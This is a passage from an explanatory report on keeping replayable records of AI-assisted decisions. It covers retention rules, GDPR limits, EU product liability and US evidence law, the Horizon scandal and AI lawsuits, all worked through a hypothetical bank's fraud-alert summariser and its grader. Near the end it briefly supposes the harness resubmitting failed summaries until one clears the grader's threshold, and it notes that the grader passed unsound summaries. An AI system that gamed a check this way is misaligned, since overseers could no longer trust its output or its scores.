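California's employment rules come closer to requiring the records a replay needs. Since 1 October 2025, employers covered by the state's civil rights regulations have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to develop or customise the system for that employer. For a rejected job applicant, the employer should still have the application and the system's score. But those might not be enough to repeat the scoring, because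 the rules do not expressly require the employer to keep a working copy of the model.

### How a six-month limit would affect the March record

Suppose the bank had set a separate retention period for each kind of file, and had applied the six-month minimum to its logs although the Act did not require it to keep any logs. Suppose it had also replaced the grader in June and deleted the old version three months later.

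| Item | Retention period | Still available in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, retrieved text, score and verdict in the harness's log | Six months | No, deleted on 4 September |
| The grader's own log | Six months | No, deleted on 4 September |
| Grader version 3 | Three months after replacement | No, deleted in September |
| Analyst's action and note | Five years | Yes, until March 2031 |
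| Pass rule and prompt versions | Ten years | Yes |
| The system's answers on the 500 test alerts | Ten years | Yes |

In November, the reviewer could count the 480 agreements again and read the analyst's note, "Payments match both February invoices". If the invoices still existed, the reviewer could compare them with the payments. But the summary the analyst relied on would be gone, along with every record of the 0.91, leaving only the outside auditor's checkpoint for 4 March.

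Keeping the logs for longer would not have been enough, because the reviewer would have had the summary but not the grader. A replay becomes impossible once the bank deletes any file needed for it. The bank should therefore set one retention period for all these files, including the model weights and the software that runs them, and check that no department's routine clean-up deletes any of them early.

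To choose that period, the bank can start with its own review schedule. If it examines each calendar year's alerts by the end of the following June, an alert closed on 2 January 2026 might not be reviewed until 30 June 2027, almost 18 months later. With a shorter period, the bank could delete some alerts' records before their first scheduled review. Later questions from customers and regulators, and the time limits for liability claims, may justify a longer period.

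### Data-protection limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as necessary for their purposes. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data-protection law still applies, so a company cannot use the Act's minimum retention period to justify keeping every log indefinitely.

If analysts close 2,000 alerts a month and each replay record contains copies of 23 bank records, after five years the bank will hold 120,000 case files with about 2.8 million copied records. Many will concern customers nobody had good reason to suspect. A thief or a curious employee could learn a great deal from these records.

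The bank can store fewer copies if its customer database keeps old versions, because the replay record then needs only a reference to each version and a hash of its text. This works only if the database keeps those versions for at least as long as the bank keeps the replay record, and if the bank can still read them after changing its software.

EU rules against money laundering already require banks to keep customer and transaction records for five years after the business relationship ends. Where these rules cover the 23 records, keeping the summary, the score and the analyst's reason for just as long adds fairly little personal data, which is a strong argument for storing the complete March record for five years. After the first 18 months, the bank could give access only to people investigating a specific question.

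Before it starts collecting records, the bank should write down their purpose and how long it will keep them. A purpose such as "to answer challenges to closed alerts" would explain why it needs the summary and the grader's score. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that the law requires an organisation to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. But a bank would find it hard to justify keeping everything just because a dispute is conceivable.

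Some tests cannot remain fully replayable under EU law. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems when other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose a lender tests whether its system treats ethnic groups equally. After deleting the data, the lender may still have the system's answers, but nobody can sort them by group again. Here too, an independent party could recompute and sign the results before the lender deletes the data.

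The bank also needs a way to stop routine deletion as soon as someone questions a decision. The order to stop must reach every team that holds part of the record, including the one that manages old models. If the first question about alert 55213 had come in August, such an order could have saved the March files despite the six-month limit.

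## Using the record in a liability dispute

Suppose the bank kept the complete March record, and the November review finds that the two February invoices behind alert 55213 were forged. The customer, an incorporated building firm, had been paying a fraudster. It paid him another €60,000 after the analyst closed the alert. It now sues the bank, arguing that a proper investigation in March would have stopped the later payments.

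The firm first has to show that the bank owed it a duty to look out for this kind of fraud. The law on that differs between countries, and no replay record can settle it. If there was such a duty, the court will ask whether the bank was careless and whether its carelessness caused the loss. The record can help answer both questions if it has been kept, disclosed to the other side and admitted as evidence.

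### What the record shows about each party

The firm could blame the company that made the model, the bank that built a system around it, or the analyst who closed the alert.

| Party | Evidence that could help it | Evidence that could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | In playback, the bank's software drops a payment before the model receives it | The model received the payment and left it out, although its maker had recommended it for such work |
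| Bank | It set the pass rule beforehand and checked the exact text that the analyst saw | In its January test, the system caught one of five necessary escalations among invoice payments, and the grader passed 40 percent of unsound summaries |
| Analyst | The screen showed a green "Check passed: 0.91" and mentioned no limits | The analyst opened 3 of the 23 bank records before closing the alert |

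The January figures count against the bank much more than against the analyst, because the bank had them and the screen did not show them. In most legal systems an employer is liable for its staff's carelessness at work, so the firm would normally sue the bank rather than the analyst. The analyst's part of the record may matter more in a disciplinary hearing. Zhao and colleagues stress that an audit verdict does not establish what a person intended or who is legally responsible. A court has to infer intent from other evidence and decide responsibility under the law.

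### Preserving and disclosing the record

American federal courts expect a party to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic data because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the data cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

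The bank would therefore have to stop routine deletion in November at the latest, including deletion of the old grader, because the firm's expert may want to re-score the summary.

In an American lawsuit, the firm could ask for more than the record of one alert, and would probably demand the 500 test results, the rejected prompt versions and the emails in which staff discussed the threshold. Judges limit such demands to what is proportionate and can restrict who sees customer data or trade secrets. In much of continental Europe, parties have fewer rights to each other's documents, which makes it harder to sue over a product whose workings only the manufacturer knows.

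### The EU's revised product liability rules

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The EU's first directive on the subject dates from 1985. One reason for replacing it, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, was that injured people had difficulty gathering evidence about complex technology. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product and gives injured people new ways to obtain evidence.

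The new directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new text originally said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring national laws into force. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

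Suppose a hospital buys an AI triage system that comes onto the market in 2027. The system's summary leaves out a symptom of a stroke, and the patient, who suffers lasting injury, sues the manufacturer. The case could then go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
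3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the patient proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.
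5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The presumption against withholding covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer that never recorded its system's outputs has nothing to withhold. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by treating the lack of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules, which leads to a presumption of defect. That will matter for high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's logging duties start. Until then, the patient would have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

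A poor system evaluation could hurt a manufacturer even if nobody can replay the disputed output. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case, decided under the old directive, about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could treat a device from such a group as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. The reasoning may not apply easily to a language model, because people expect a pacemaker almost never to fail, while there is no agreed normal failure rate for AI summaries. But if the manufacturer's own tests showed that the system missed 40 percent of urgent cases, the patient's lawyer would cite the ruling.

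Liability here depends on whether the product was safe enough, so a record of careful work is not in itself a defence. The manufacturer does have a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A record of passed tests would not establish this if a better test already existed. Member states may also restrict this defence or keep older laws that exclude it. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after launch if the defect came from a software update under its control, so it needs evaluation records for every update.

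The directive applies to the hospital only if it developed or substantially modified the system. If a doctor ignored a clear warning, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. A record of the doctor's screen would be useful in a dispute over that recovery.

The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take long to appear. A manufacturer that keeps individual logs for only six months could therefore face a claim years after deleting the log that would have cleared it.

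None of this helps the building firm. The bank counts as a manufacturer because it developed the system for its own use, but the directive covers only damage to natural persons and excludes purely financial losses. The bank was also already using the system in March 2026, which is too early for the directive to apply. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims, with disclosure duties for high-risk systems and a presumption that a proven fault had caused the AI system's output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so that October. The firm's claim therefore depends on national negligence and contract law.

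### Getting the record into evidence in the United States

If the case were in an American federal court, the bank would first have to *authenticate* its record by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the bank says it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it can do this for the output of a computer process by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify such records in writing and can use matching hashes to show that a copy is exact. The hashes and outside checkpoints in the March record would make authentication easy, but authentication does not establish that the contents are true.

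The next obstacle is the rule against *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The analyst's note, "Payments match both February invoices", is hearsay if the bank uses it to prove that the payments matched. The business-records exception admits a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy. A note that analysts must write before closing any alert fits this exception well, but an account that the analyst writes for the lawyers in November probably does not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because its main use was in litigation.

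The building firm has an easier task because a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. An email in which a bank manager called the grader "useless on omissions" could therefore be admitted without the exception.

The score of 0.91 raises a different problem, because no person stated it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, writes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If an expert witness relies on AI output, Rule 702 requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. But the rule does not clearly cover output presented by a witness who only ran the system.

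Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying similar requirements to AI output offered without an expert. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and opinions differed widely. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already facing the problem, particularly in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Some critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

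Most commenters thought the original wording, "machine-generated evidence", covered too much. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, points out that courts routinely use electronic timecards and the audit trails of health records without an expert. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party must notify its opponent that it will offer AI output and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof.

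In June 2026 the committee that oversees Furman's sent the draft rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman's committee also planned a small conference on the draft for that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Whether such a rule would affect the bank depends on how it used the 0.91 score. If the bank used the score to prove that its records supported the summary, it would be treating the score much like an expert's opinion and would need evidence of the grader's error rates. If it wanted to prove only what the analyst saw before closing the alert, it would need the stored screen, and the score's accuracy would not matter.

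### The Post Office Horizon case

After admitting a record, a court still has to decide how far to trust it. For years, British courts trusted records from Horizon, a faulty accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed contractors who run many of those branches, had to repay shortfalls they could not explain.

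Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, for example, a sub-postmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 to another branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded £32,000, leaving a false shortfall of £24,000. In many other branches, the Post Office treated shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting. It brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it investigated its own claimed losses and controlled the evidence. There were more than 900 wrongful convictions, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

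The defendants could see Horizon's totals but could not examine the software. In 2010 a court sent Seema Misra to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked judges to stop the case because disclosure was inadequate, but the judges refused. Fujitsu kept more detailed records, including an audit log of transactions and a list of known errors, but in many cases the Post Office did not obtain the log or disclose the list. In August 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a call about problems with Horizon. He reminded the Post Office of its duty to record and retain such material.

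A group of 555 claimants led by former sub-postmaster Alan Bates sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the victims, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

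A record from a second writer would have helped more than better protection of Horizon's records. The receiving branch's own cash count would have shown that only £8,000 had arrived. Protection alone would not have been enough, because a hash chain would have preserved the false £32,000, and replaying the same key presses through the same software might well have produced it again.

### The English presumption that computers work

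A change in English law made it easier to rely on evidence from Horizon. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and that courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the other side shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it was.

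*The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath-testing machines. An accounting network is far harder to understand from outside. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, anyone who wants to rebut the presumption needs evidence they are unlikely to get without access to the system.

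The ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover accounting systems, automated fraud detection and AI, but not text messages or breathalyser readings. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, had the impression that the minister would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also read out examples from the minister's letter: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output.

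Reform through procedural rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), in force since October, leaves the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Minutes*, 2026). If that limit also applies to computer evidence, rules could require more disclosure but could not abolish the existing presumption that computers work correctly. Meanwhile, the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the branch software that preceded Horizon.

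If the building firm sued in England, the presumption would help the bank establish that its harness had recorded the score correctly. It should not help the bank establish that the summary was sound, because a grader can work as its designers intended and still pass unsound summaries.

### Records in lawsuits over AI decisions

In AI cases, the parties often disagree about whether a person or a program made the decision. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday's software screens job applicants for employers, and one of his rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California cited the timing of his rejections when she allowed him to argue that Workday's software had screened him out and that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over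 to join his age-discrimination claim. A vendor therefore cannot assume that only its customers will have to answer for a decision.

Patients' families sued the US insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They say the insurer cut off care by relying on the tool instead of a doctor's judgement. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract, because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. Records of what the doctors opened, changed and signed could settle whether the insurer kept that promise, much as the viewing times at Cigna might.

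The families also allege an error rate of 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is a poor estimate of the error rate for all denials. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to review a random sample of denials from the insurer's records. The rulings in both lawsuits decided only which claims could continue, not whether the allegations were true.

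### Whether a good record protects its keeper

A careful organisation has good reason to want a full record. Negligence law asks what a reasonable organisation would have done with the knowledge it had at the time, but people who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious all along. The March record shows what the bank knew on 4 March, when nobody there had reason to think the invoices were forged. It also shows a rule set in advance, a check on the exact text and a named analyst with authority to decide. In The Regulatory Review, Bouzoukas warns that a review without such a record depends on inference and narrative. Without the record, the bank would have to rely in court on an analyst's memory of one alert out of thousands.

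The same files can prove that the bank knew about a danger, because they include the January figures on the grader and on invoice payments. If the bank had never broken down its results, it could at least have said that it did not know. If the harness had also resubmitted failed summaries until one passed, a list of scores such as 0.79, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.91 would be very hard to explain to a judge.

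Courts also ask what a defendant should have known, which weakens that excuse, since the breakdown would have taken only a few minutes. What the bank did with the figures matters more. Invoice payments made up 29 of the 476 test alerts that the system dismissed, which would be about 120 alerts in a month with 2,000 closures. At the error rate in the January test, about 17 of those 120 should have been escalated, or about 6 at the low end of the uncertainty range. If a full investigation takes an hour, the bank could have investigated all of them in about 120 hours a month. American judges often weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent, and many would expect a bank to take this one.

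So the record would probably help a bank that had sent invoice alerts to a person after the January test, and hurt the case of one that had changed nothing. The second bank might still win on causation. It could give the 23 stored records to ten experienced investigators who do not know the outcome, and ask whether they would have escalated the alert. If nine of them accepted the forged invoices as genuine, a full investigation in March would probably not have stopped the later payments. The firm would ask for investigators not employed by the bank, and point out that a real investigator could have telephoned the supposed supplier.

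### The incentive to record less

A cautious lawyer might conclude that the bank should test less, write less down and delete sooner. The instruction that Clarke described shows that organisations are tempted to do this. In American law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes one reason to do so, because the firm could not use the bank's repair, the new prompt it adopted in June, to prove that the bank had been negligent in March. Candid test results have no similar protection. Sending them through the legal department would not reliably hide them, because legal privilege covers communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts.

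The law penalises some missing records but not others. Someone who destroys evidence during a lawsuit risks losing the case, and under the new EU directive, a manufacturer that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. But Rule 37(e) does not punish a company for records it never made, and the directive's presumptions do not apply to the building firm's claim. For an AI system outside the high-risk category, an organisation that keeps almost no records may well be in a better legal position than one that measures its failures and ignores them.

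Courts could narrow that advantage by treating the lack of an ordinary, inexpensive record as evidence of carelessness. They would have to allow for small organisations and data-protection limits, but a bank that already logs every payment could hardly argue that storing one summary and its score was too much trouble. If the bank had no March record, the building firm's lawyer could argue that it had been careless, and the bank would not have the score of 0.91, the analyst's note or the stored invoices to use in its defence.
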